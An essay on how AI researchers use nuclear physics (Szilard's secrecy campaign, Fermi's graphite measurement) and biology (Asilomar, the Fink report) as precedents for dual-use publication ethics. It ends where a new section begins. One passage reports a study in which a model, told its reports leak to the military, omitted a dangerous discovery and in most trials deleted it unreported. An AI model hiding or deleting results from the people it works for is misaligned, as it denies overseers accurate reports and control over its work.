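# Nuclear physics and biology as precedents in AI research ethics

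## Why AI researchers cite physicists and biologists

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but others could also use its results to cause serious harm. The classic cases come from nuclear physics in the first half of the twentieth century. Most of the later debate has been about biology, and artificial intelligence has become part of it only recently. An AI researcher may publish a method, code or a trained model that a stranger later uses for fraud, surveillance or an attack. Harm that others do with a published result against its author's intention is called downstream misuse, and it raises the question of whether the author bears any responsibility.

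People who discuss how AI researchers should handle dangerous knowledge often argue from precedent, drawing conclusions from how earlier fields handled theirs. Physicists once kept papers on uranium out of the journals, and biologists once halted a line of experiments until they had rules for doing them safely. Some people infer that AI researchers should do the same, and others that they should not.

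The term "dual-use" has two meanings. In export law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. Research ethicists use the term to distinguish beneficial uses from harmful ones, whether military or civilian. *Responsibilities or Requirements* (Husbands, 2014) gives the usual definition in biology: work that scientists undertake for beneficial purposes but that someone could misuse to cause deliberate harm. Read literally, this definition covers nearly everything. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) points out that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes and that it would be very strange to blame the manufacturer. It suggests limiting the term to technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas,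 2014) instead limits dual-use problems to cases where the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the researcher may go ahead. Journal editors and governments can face such problems as well as scientists, on this account.

### What responsibility depends on

Suppose a group releases software that imitates any person's voice. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used voice synthesis as their example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. A swindler then telephones a pensioner in her grandson's voice. Three considerations bear on whether the group shares the blame:

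- Was the harm foreseeable? Telephone fraud is an obvious use for a cloned voice.
- Did the group's contribution make a difference? If a rival was about to release equivalent software, the swindler would have had it within the week.
- Could the group have prevented the harm? It might have published the paper and kept back the trained model.

Good intentions are a weak excuse for harm that a person could have foreseen. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) imagine a machine that kills a random person whenever somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who has never heard of the machine and triggers it is not to blame for the death. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame, even if he refused to think about where it would land, because blame depends on what he could have foreseen. Biologists have had a similar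 standard since 2005, when the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, issued a statement on biosecurity that the academies of more than 60 countries endorsed. In it, the panel asked scientists to consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work and added that a good conscience does not excuse ignoring misuse (*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*).

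Douglas accepts the usual reply that nobody can predict what others will do with an idea, but denies that it settles anything. A government deciding whether to let arms makers sell to rebels in a civil war cannot predict the results well either, and few people would let it ignore them. A harder problem, at least for AI, is that foreseeability is too easy a standard to meet. Trusilo and Danks hold that almost any civilian AI system could foreseeably be used in armed conflict. If so, foreseeability hardly separates a careless developer from a careful one, and the judgment has to rest mostly on the other two considerations.

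The argument that an author made no difference depends on counterfactual possession, the chance that an attacker or defender would get the knowledge even if the author never published it. If that chance is high, withholding looks pointless. Douglas raises three doubts. First, scientists sometimes do cause real delays. In 2012, for example, influenza researchers agreed to pause certain experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. Second, small delays may add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. The third doubt is about complicity, so evidence about rival laboratories would not settle it. A person can have reason not to join a group that does wrong even when her own share changes nothing, much as people think about their carbon footprints.

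Preventing harm involves more people than the researcher. In *Taking due care* (2008), Kuhlau and colleagues set out criteria for preventable harm and used them to test duties that others had proposed for life scientists. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), a report on a survey in the field of text-generating systems, opens with a modest claim about AI researchers' duty, that because they may be able to avoid or reduce some misuse, they have a responsibility to learn how. But the researcher is often not the person best placed to act. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones (2026) asks who is in a position to notice a risk and whether they have the means to respond, a question that also applies to funders, institutions and governments.

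The view at the far end, which Douglas calls scientific isolationism, is that scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally appraising its likely uses. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, came close to it when he said that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue about it afterwards. Douglas thinks the best case for a limited version is a division of moral labour, in which scientists do the science and expert bodies judge its uses. But this excuses scientists only if the expert bodies do their part, and in 2014 he found that no such body existed for many kinds of research. Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, also take a middle position. They reject the claim that scientists alone are responsible, partly because scientists are prone to bias when weighing the risks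 and benefits of their own studies, but they also reject the claim that scientists need not consider misuse.

### The episodes people cite

The same few episodes recur in the AI literature.

- 1939–40: The physicist Leo Szilard presses colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and American journals begin to hold papers back.
- 1942–45: The Manhattan Project, a secret United States programme, builds the first atomic bombs.
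- 1955: Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others sign a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war.
- 1957: Scientists from both sides of the Cold War hold the first Pugwash conference, in a village in Nova Scotia.
- 1975: Biologists meet at Asilomar, in California, to agree on guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms.
- 2004: A committee of the US National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink publishes a report on biological research that terrorists might misuse.
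- 2011 onward: Two laboratories make H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between ferrets, and a dispute follows over gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous in order to study it.

### How the episodes reached AI

In 2013 a history of ethically concerned scientists appeared on an internet forum where people discussed the risks of AI. It ran from Leonardo da Vinci, who would not publish his plans for submarines, through Szilard to Paul Berg, a biologist who called off one of his own experiments. It was written to counter the attitude that scientists are not responsible for how their work is used, but many readers thought it was a plea for secrecy. A revision removed the opening's mention of hiding one's work and added a paragraph explaining that the history recommended no particular approach, as some of the scientists had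 hidden results, others had changed fields, and others had campaigned in public. People still cite the same scientists in support of quite different advice.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors, including OpenAI staff. It recommended that AI researchers let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and that the field adopt good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, chiefly computer security rather than physics. It also asked what AI could learn from the norms and institutions of other dual-use technologies, and cited biologists' debate over gain-of-function research as a model of healthy discussion. It proposed studying pre-publication review, in which a paper is assessed for potential misuse before it appears. Brundage and colleagues warned that restricting the spread of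 code would probably not fully succeed on its own, since some people would not comply and well-resourced actors could steal it. They also warned that companies might cite public safety when their real motive was commercial.

In August 2018, Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reported that some experts had begun to question whether research should be published by default. It noted that if computer science withheld results, it would be joining nuclear, military and intelligence research.

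The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, examined older fields more systematically in its work on publication norms. It took the idea of biosafety levels from biology, where laboratory work is sorted by risk and each level has fixed precautions. AI researchers might sort their work the same way and attach a publication strategy to each class. The Partnership cited the Manhattan Project as perhaps the most extreme case of secrecy in research, along with the American "born secret" rule, which classifies information about nuclear weapons by default. It also noted that practices from other fields don't always transfer to AI. Researchers who find a software flaw can warn the company that makes the software before telling the public, but those who learn how to fake realistic video have nobody obvious to warn, because the weakness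 is in human eyesight. The Partnership left open the questions of when secrecy had caused problems and whether limits on information had ever worked well. Its 2021 white paper made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

AI researchers have cited physicists and biologists more often since then. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compared the 2023 call to pause the training of the largest language models with the biologists' moratorium of the 1970s, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (November 2026) applied the comparison to AI models themselves. They gave models the role of a research agent that has made a dangerous discovery, and told them that the agent's reports often leak to the military. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the discovery out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the trials it deleted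 the result without reporting it.

### Four readings of the same history

One camp concludes that scientists can and should limit what they publish. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviews practice in biology, nuclear technology and computer security and recommends stricter rules for AI companies, including internal review boards and a risk questionnaire before publication. Much of their argument is that a laboratory can release a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. They add that open publication helps everyone, including the least cautious developers.

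Others think the record shows that secrecy fails or backfires. A critic of the 2013 history argued that someone else will soon repeat a withheld discovery, that secrets leak, and that if scrupulous researchers stop, only unscrupulous ones will continue. The critic accepted that hiding the Manhattan Project from the Nazis had been right, which leaves the two sides arguing over how exceptional AI is. The Partnership on AI warned that a company could use responsible publication as a cover for protecting its intellectual property. It also noted that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, some people asked whether the nuclear field needed more openness.

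A third reading emphasizes scientists' political responsibility more than restrictions on publication. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, draws a lesson for AI from the Manhattan Project: scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral and political responsibility. People who think this way look to Pugwash more than to Szilard's efforts to keep papers out of print. But withholding a paper can also be a political act. After Hiroshima, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to send a paper to a researcher at an aircraft company, and sent his refusal to the *Atlantic Monthly*. He admitted that the researcher could get the paper anyway, but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue.

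Some writers doubt that these precedents show much about AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), caution AI researchers against applying other fields' lessons directly, and suggest comparing several fields and asking what is peculiar to AI. Trusilo and Danks argue that AI is peculiar because it can improve other technologies across the board, whereas aircraft technology can carry a missile but cannot design a new one. They conclude that AI developers are still responsible for foreseeable uses, but that this responsibility needs a new account. By contrast, Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, calls the making of the atomic bomb perhaps the only precedent that sheds light on people who build a superintelligence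 they fear, while granting some differences.

### Three tests for a precedent

These readings differ on facts as well as values, so it helps to ask of every episode whether it happened as told, whether the scientists' action caused the result, and whether AI is similar in the way that matters.

The evidence for whether an episode happened as told is in letters, minutes, journal archives and the work of historians who have studied them. Participants' later accounts need to be read with care. Drollette (2026), in *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story*, describes how the project co-opted the press to present a benevolent picture of atomic power and play down the human toll of the bombings. Stories about scientists who campaigned against weapons can also be oversimplified. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's account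 of Cold War experts who publicly campaigned for arms control while privately working for weapons makers.

Causation is harder to establish, because it requires judging what would have happened otherwise. A conference may have had little effect on a treaty that followed it. Useful evidence includes the records of rival programmes, when others independently made the same discovery, and what changed when a restriction began or ended, all of which is stronger evidence than the scientists' own belief that they made a difference.

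Which similarities between AI and an earlier field matter depends on the lesson being drawn. If the lesson is that withholding papers slows an adversary, it matters whether the adversary also needs scarce materials and large factories, as a bomb-builder does, or only a copy of a file. If the lesson is that scientists can agree on a pause, it matters how many of them there are and who employs them. Theory helps identify which features should matter. To find out whether they do, researchers have to look at how soon others reproduced what AI developers withheld and what people did with it once it was available.

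## Nuclear physics: what the historical record shows

Most of the evidence about the physicists is archival: letters, telegrams, withheld manuscripts, later interviews, and some 400 German reports that an American mission collected at the end of the war. These sources show who knew what, in what order things happened and often why people acted, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. Comparing countries comes closest to testing that. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calls the bomb "something of a natural experiment" because all five major powers in the war attempted it. But five countries is a small sample, and they also differed in money, raw materials and luck.

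### Szilard's patent

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron hits a nucleus and knocks out two more, each of those can hit another nucleus, and the energy released multiplies. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 so that it would stay secret.

In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of government secrecy, argues that Szilard never expected his patent to stop the Germans, though people often describe it as the start of nuclear secrecy. Szilard wanted British officials to take an interest and pay for experiments, but they did neither. There was also little to hide, since nobody had yet discovered fission and the patent relied on a reaction nobody had observed.

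In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he had in mind, and some suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

### The campaign of 1939

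Szilard was already in New York when news of fission arrived in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming that the danger was real. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs what happened next from the participants' papers and interviews.

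On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he suspected of looking for the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. He said only that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission and asked for help for a refugee scientist, but he did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

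The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay them.

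At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of the French physicists, cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and so did a group in Washington that was also working on fission.

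The objections Weart found Niels Bohr raising in the spring of 1939 were practical. Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought it would be hard to keep important results from military experts. He agreed to cooperate anyway, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing. Accounts of this episode often say instead that he objected on principle, and Ord describes him as believing that science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes.

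Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but his group also wanted credit for its discoveries, which would help it raise money for nuclear power research. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan, and neither Fermi nor Bohr had written in support. They had also learned of a news release about the Washington group that made the main facts seem already public, though that group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

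The usual lesson is that this publication set off the German programme. Weart says the April paper prompted German scientists to write to the authorities, and the authorities did call a meeting of experts. But Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, date the meeting to 24 April, only two days after the paper came out, which leaves very little time for someone to read it, write to a ministry and have an official summon the experts. If the date is right, the March paper is a likelier trigger. Ord puts the meeting on 29 April, which would fit either paper.

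The idea of a chain reaction would have spread anyway. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer thought of it within about a week of one another. Counting the neutrons was much harder, and Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing that kind of experiment. An agreement between them might therefore have caused some delay, but the archives can't show how much.

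### The papers withheld in 1940

Szilard tried again after war broke out. The American government would not help, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back his own paper, which calculated that a reactor would probably work, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. When he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had decided in favour of publishing in 1939, now asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret.

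In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on getting energy from uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 turns into a new element, later named plutonium, which chemists can separate from the uranium far more easily than they can separate one form of uranium from another. Turner delayed publication at Szilard's request.

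Ord's dates suggest that withholding Turner's paper did little to delay the Germans, who worked out the same idea in July 1940. The British reached it in early 1941. Soviet physicists learned of it only in 1943, through spies, but withholding the paper doesn't fully explain that delay. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley had published the first step, making neptunium, and the Soviets overlooked their paper until the spies' reports led them to it.

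The neptunium paper drew protests from as far away as Britain, and these protests helped settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing that they send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publication. The committee would release harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had already suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications they needed for their careers.

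Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled what American journals printed about fission, without government involvement. Fear of Germany made this possible. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Wellerstein considers the self-censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it created lasting institutions. Between 1939 and 1943, civilian officials and then the Army gradually took over the system, which its founders had thought would be temporary.

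### Did the graphite result matter?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is a good candidate if it is pure enough. Physicists measure absorption as an area, here in millibarns, and a lower figure is better. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi obtained 3.0 for carbon, the result Fermi agreed to withhold. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg obtained 7.5, with an uncertainty of 1. A colleague had calculated that no reactor could work above 7.8. Bothe advised against graphite, and Germany turned to heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

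Fermi's silence may have prevented Germany from building a reactor. Weart wrote that publishing the graphite figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats the view that Bothe's error forced the Germans to depend on heavy water. Ord also thinks the silence probably prevented a German reactor, but he gives a reason for doubt. Soviet physicists published an accurate graphite result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

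The German reports give a stronger reason. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) shows that German scientists soon suspected what was wrong with Bothe's figure. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil graphite. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported that boron might explain the high reading, and by March 1942 he had measured about seven boron atoms per million in Bothe's graphite. In its February 1942 review, the German army also mentioned the boron and accepted that the true figure for carbon was probably lower, but it still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had predicted a value of 3.0 in 1939, the same number Fermi later withheld.

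Park and colleagues also recalculated the wartime measurements, because both sides had used the wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The last column gives the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities combined.

| Graphite | Absorption as first reported (millibarns) | Absorption corrected (millibarns) | Impurities as boron (parts per million by mass) |
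|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens (Germany) | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX (United States) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer (United States) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT (United States, used in the first reactor) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | – |

The two best American graphites were made from an unusually clean petroleum coke produced in Pennsylvania. The makers of AGOT also used hotter furnaces, but heat does not remove boron. Park and colleagues estimate that finding the right coke mattered about twice as much as purifying it. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelworks were short of every kind of coke.

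The Americans nearly gave up on graphite as well. In January 1941, Fermi and Bothe burned graphite within two weeks of each other to measure the impurities in its ash, and both found less absorption than they should have. Szilard and Hanle each suspected that boron was escaping during the burning. A physicist at an American graphite company dismissed the idea for much the same reason Bothe did. Fermi's figure of 3.0 is close to the modern value for pure carbon, but this was partly luck. He had measured commercial graphite, which should have given a higher reading, and errors in his method lowered the figure.

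Some evidence points the other way. In 1947 a former Siemens factory director told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that this was probably right. Park and colleagues suspect that the director was thinking of hotter furnaces, which would have left the boron in place. Heisenberg was not a neutral witness either, since he later blamed the whole problem on air gaps in Bothe's apparatus, an explanation that Park and colleagues' calculations rule out.

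The popular claim is therefore probably wrong. Fermi's paper would have given the Germans a number they already had, and it would not have supplied them with clean coke. It might still have encouraged them to look harder for pure graphite, by showing that a leading American group thought graphite promising. Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard reached a similar view of his whole campaign. According to *New report*, a summary of the study by the AI safety organization MIRI, his efforts probably slowed the German project when averaged over the ways events might have gone, but they may not have made much difference because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons.

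### What the silence gave away

Secrecy also helped the Soviet Union, one of the countries it was meant to exclude. Ord reports that Soviet scientists realized in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals. Historians usually credit the physicist Georgy Flerov, who looked for responses to his own work on fission, found that the Americans had stopped publishing, and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research by then, so the missing papers were only one of several clues.

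Ord argues that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible, because governments were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might never work. When a whole subject vanishes from the journals, rivals can guess that someone is taking it seriously, which is a valuable clue. Deleting a single sentence can have a similar effect. The first release of the official American report on the bomb, in August 1945, mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The second release left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned that the problem was important.

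### The race with Germany

Szilard also wanted the United States to work on the bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about it, and the government set up a small committee. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb was built. In his account, the turning point came in 1941, when a visitor from Britain convinced senior American scientists that a bomb was practical.

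Germany never came close to building the bomb that Szilard feared. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that a German bomb programme "was never started", rather than started and failed. The uranium project had fewer than a hundred workers and cost about a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project. Popp and de Klerk think the scientists deliberately avoided progress, while the historian Mark Walker thinks they did what they could with the resources they had. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

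Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, drew a warning for AI from this in a 2022 essay. People who believe they are racing a dangerous rival may rush to build the technology they fear, then find that the rival was hardly competing. But Szilard had good reason to worry in 1939. Germans had discovered fission, and their government soon restricted exports of uranium compounds. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew. Otto Frisch, who helped start the British programme, said he carried on because the idea was "reasonably obvious" and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

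Belfield's warning fits the later years of the war better. The physicists had grounds for starting, but for years the Allied governments did little spying on the German programme to find out whether there was still a race. Ord finds this surprising, given that fear of the German programme was a key motive for their own.

### Protest after the work was done

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building one. Very few others left for reasons of conscience. In June 1945 Szilard and several colleagues in Chicago contributed to the Franck Report, which called for a demonstration of the bomb before any use against Japan. According to the Nuclear Museum, a panel of scientists including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence rejected the report.

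On 17 July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him to consider the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had first received detailed surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him. Ord says its main effect was to encourage General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, to act against Szilard and fire many of the signatories.

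People who cite the Manhattan Project against AI developers sometimes overlook that the physicists' influence depended on timing. They had the influence that the Common Dreams essay attributes to scientists while governments needed them to explain what was possible and to build the bomb. But in 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and scientists were told to leave policy alone. By the time of the Szilard petition in July 1945, the first bombs were ready or nearly so, and its signatories had little left to withhold. If the episode supports a lesson for AI developers, it is that they should set their conditions early.

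### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

The manifesto of July 1955 was a political appeal. Its signatories urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. They also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, and the Pugwash conferences grew from that call. Rotblat helped run the conferences for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

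The Pugwash conferences gave American and Soviet scientists a way to talk when official negotiations were stuck. Admirers often credit them with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and historians commonly treat them as a useful channel between the two sides that deserves a limited share of the credit. The participants' best-known technical contribution was a 1962 proposal for sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea, but the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the treaty left underground tests out. Public alarm about fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis also pushed both leaders towards a deal.

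AI scientists have drawn on this history to argue for international cooperation. In March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and other Western and Chinese researchers issued a statement at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They said coordination between scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, and proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Like the manifesto, the statement was an appeal for political action, and it gives little guidance to a researcher deciding whether to publish a paper.

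## Biology: what voluntary limits and review achieved

Since 1974, biologists and the agencies that fund their work have written rules, applied them and sometimes withdrawn them. The record shows fairly clearly what each rule did, but it provides much less evidence of how many accidents or attacks the rules prevented, since nobody can count harms that did not happen.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar guidelines

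In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The group planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but Berg dropped the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, told him it was dangerous. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and it set up a committee led by Berg.

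In July 1974 the committee publicly asked biologists to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other used DNA from tumour viruses. The moratorium had no legal force, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it.

About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They recommended four levels of containment, matched to estimated risk, and said that some experiments should not be done yet. The precautions were both physical (such as equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside the laboratory) and biological (weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside it). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines on this model in 1976 and made them a condition of its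 grants. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

The NIH loosened the guidelines as experiments accumulated without serious accidents, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on recombinant DNA work. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce requirements for low-risk research.

### Did Asilomar avert a danger?

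Grace found that the scientists did pause and that the guidelines took hold, but that the danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so the usual story that they foresaw and prevented a disaster is probably wrong. The pause may still have been reasonable, because the scientists had little data and even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions.

It is harder to say whether the guidelines would have worked against a real danger. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, although the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. In her example, an organism escapes about once a month and precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions halve the problem if the organism causes a stomach ache, but if it destroys civilization, they only delay that by about a month.

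Grace also doubts that the scientists would necessarily have shut down a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse. Many wanted to get back to work, and a significant minority thought that nobody should ever constrain science. Berg and two other prominent participants noticed that people tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Fear of liability, as well as conscience, influenced the outcome. On the last night, law professor Roger Dworkin explained what scientists might owe if their research hurt someone. His talk frightened the audience and made them readier to accept restrictions the next day.

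### Self-government and its critics

Berg believed Asilomar showed that scientists could govern themselves. He thought they won public trust by raising the problem themselves and letting reporters watch them argue about it. The federal government never imposed further regulations on the research, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned it and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

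Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how societies govern science, reject Asilomar as a model. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), written with Krishanu Saha, they argue that a small group of scientists decided which risks counted and so narrowed what the public could debate. Hurlbut has also criticized the idea that science moves first and the law can only react, an idea he traces to how people remember Asilomar.

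The record supports much of the criticism. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, announced at the opening session that the meeting would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of people. The organizers had not planned a vote on their recommendations but held one when participants insisted. Participants approved the text overwhelmingly, but the organizers then edited it further. The organizers also declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that participants considered the experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial uses and misuse.

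Berg and Baltimore answered that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may be right, but that narrow scope limits what the precedent can show about dual-use research, because the participants set aside deliberate misuse before agreeing on how to prevent accidents.

Asilomar's limits also applied to experiments, not publication. The conference created nothing like the physicists' system for keeping papers out of print, and Berg's committee published its concerns in journals. Asilomar therefore offers little support for withholding a paper. Its closest equivalent in AI would be a limit on which systems developers train or how they test them.

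### What AI researchers borrowed

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre, where they produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One principle makes the designers of advanced AI partly responsible for its misuse, and another calls for trust and transparency among researchers. But the principles did not sort experiments by risk, and no dominant funder made following them a condition of funding, as the NIH had done with the 1976 guidelines.

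The institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI training was closer to the 1974 moratorium. The pause was to cover systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and last at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

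Grace's study offers some reasons why the biologists' moratorium held and the AI pause did not. Molecular biology was a small field in 1974, and companies had barely entered it. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that competition and commercial pressure would make such a consensus harder to reach today. Berg thought publicly funded scientists should ally with the public before commercial interests became involved. By 2023, companies were already building the most powerful AI systems.

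About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The organizers thought the original meeting had been too narrow, so they put biological weapons, AI, and the question of who should shape biotechnology's future on the agenda. The wider agenda made a single agreement less likely, and the participants issued a collection of separate appeals.

### The Fink report

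Deliberate misuse became a central concern for biologists after the anthrax letters of 2001. The same year, Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice. In its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the Fink committee listed seven classes of experiment that called for review before anyone did them or published the results. They were experiments that would:

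- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen escape detection
- help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee preferred review by scientists to new legal controls. It proposed that local biosafety committees, which already existed because of the recombinant DNA guidelines, review planned experiments and that journals review manuscripts. On the committee's advice, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only make recommendations.

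In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) proposed a way to oversee the most worrying dual-use research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still received no official response in late 2011, when two papers on bird flu reached the board.

### The H5N1 papers

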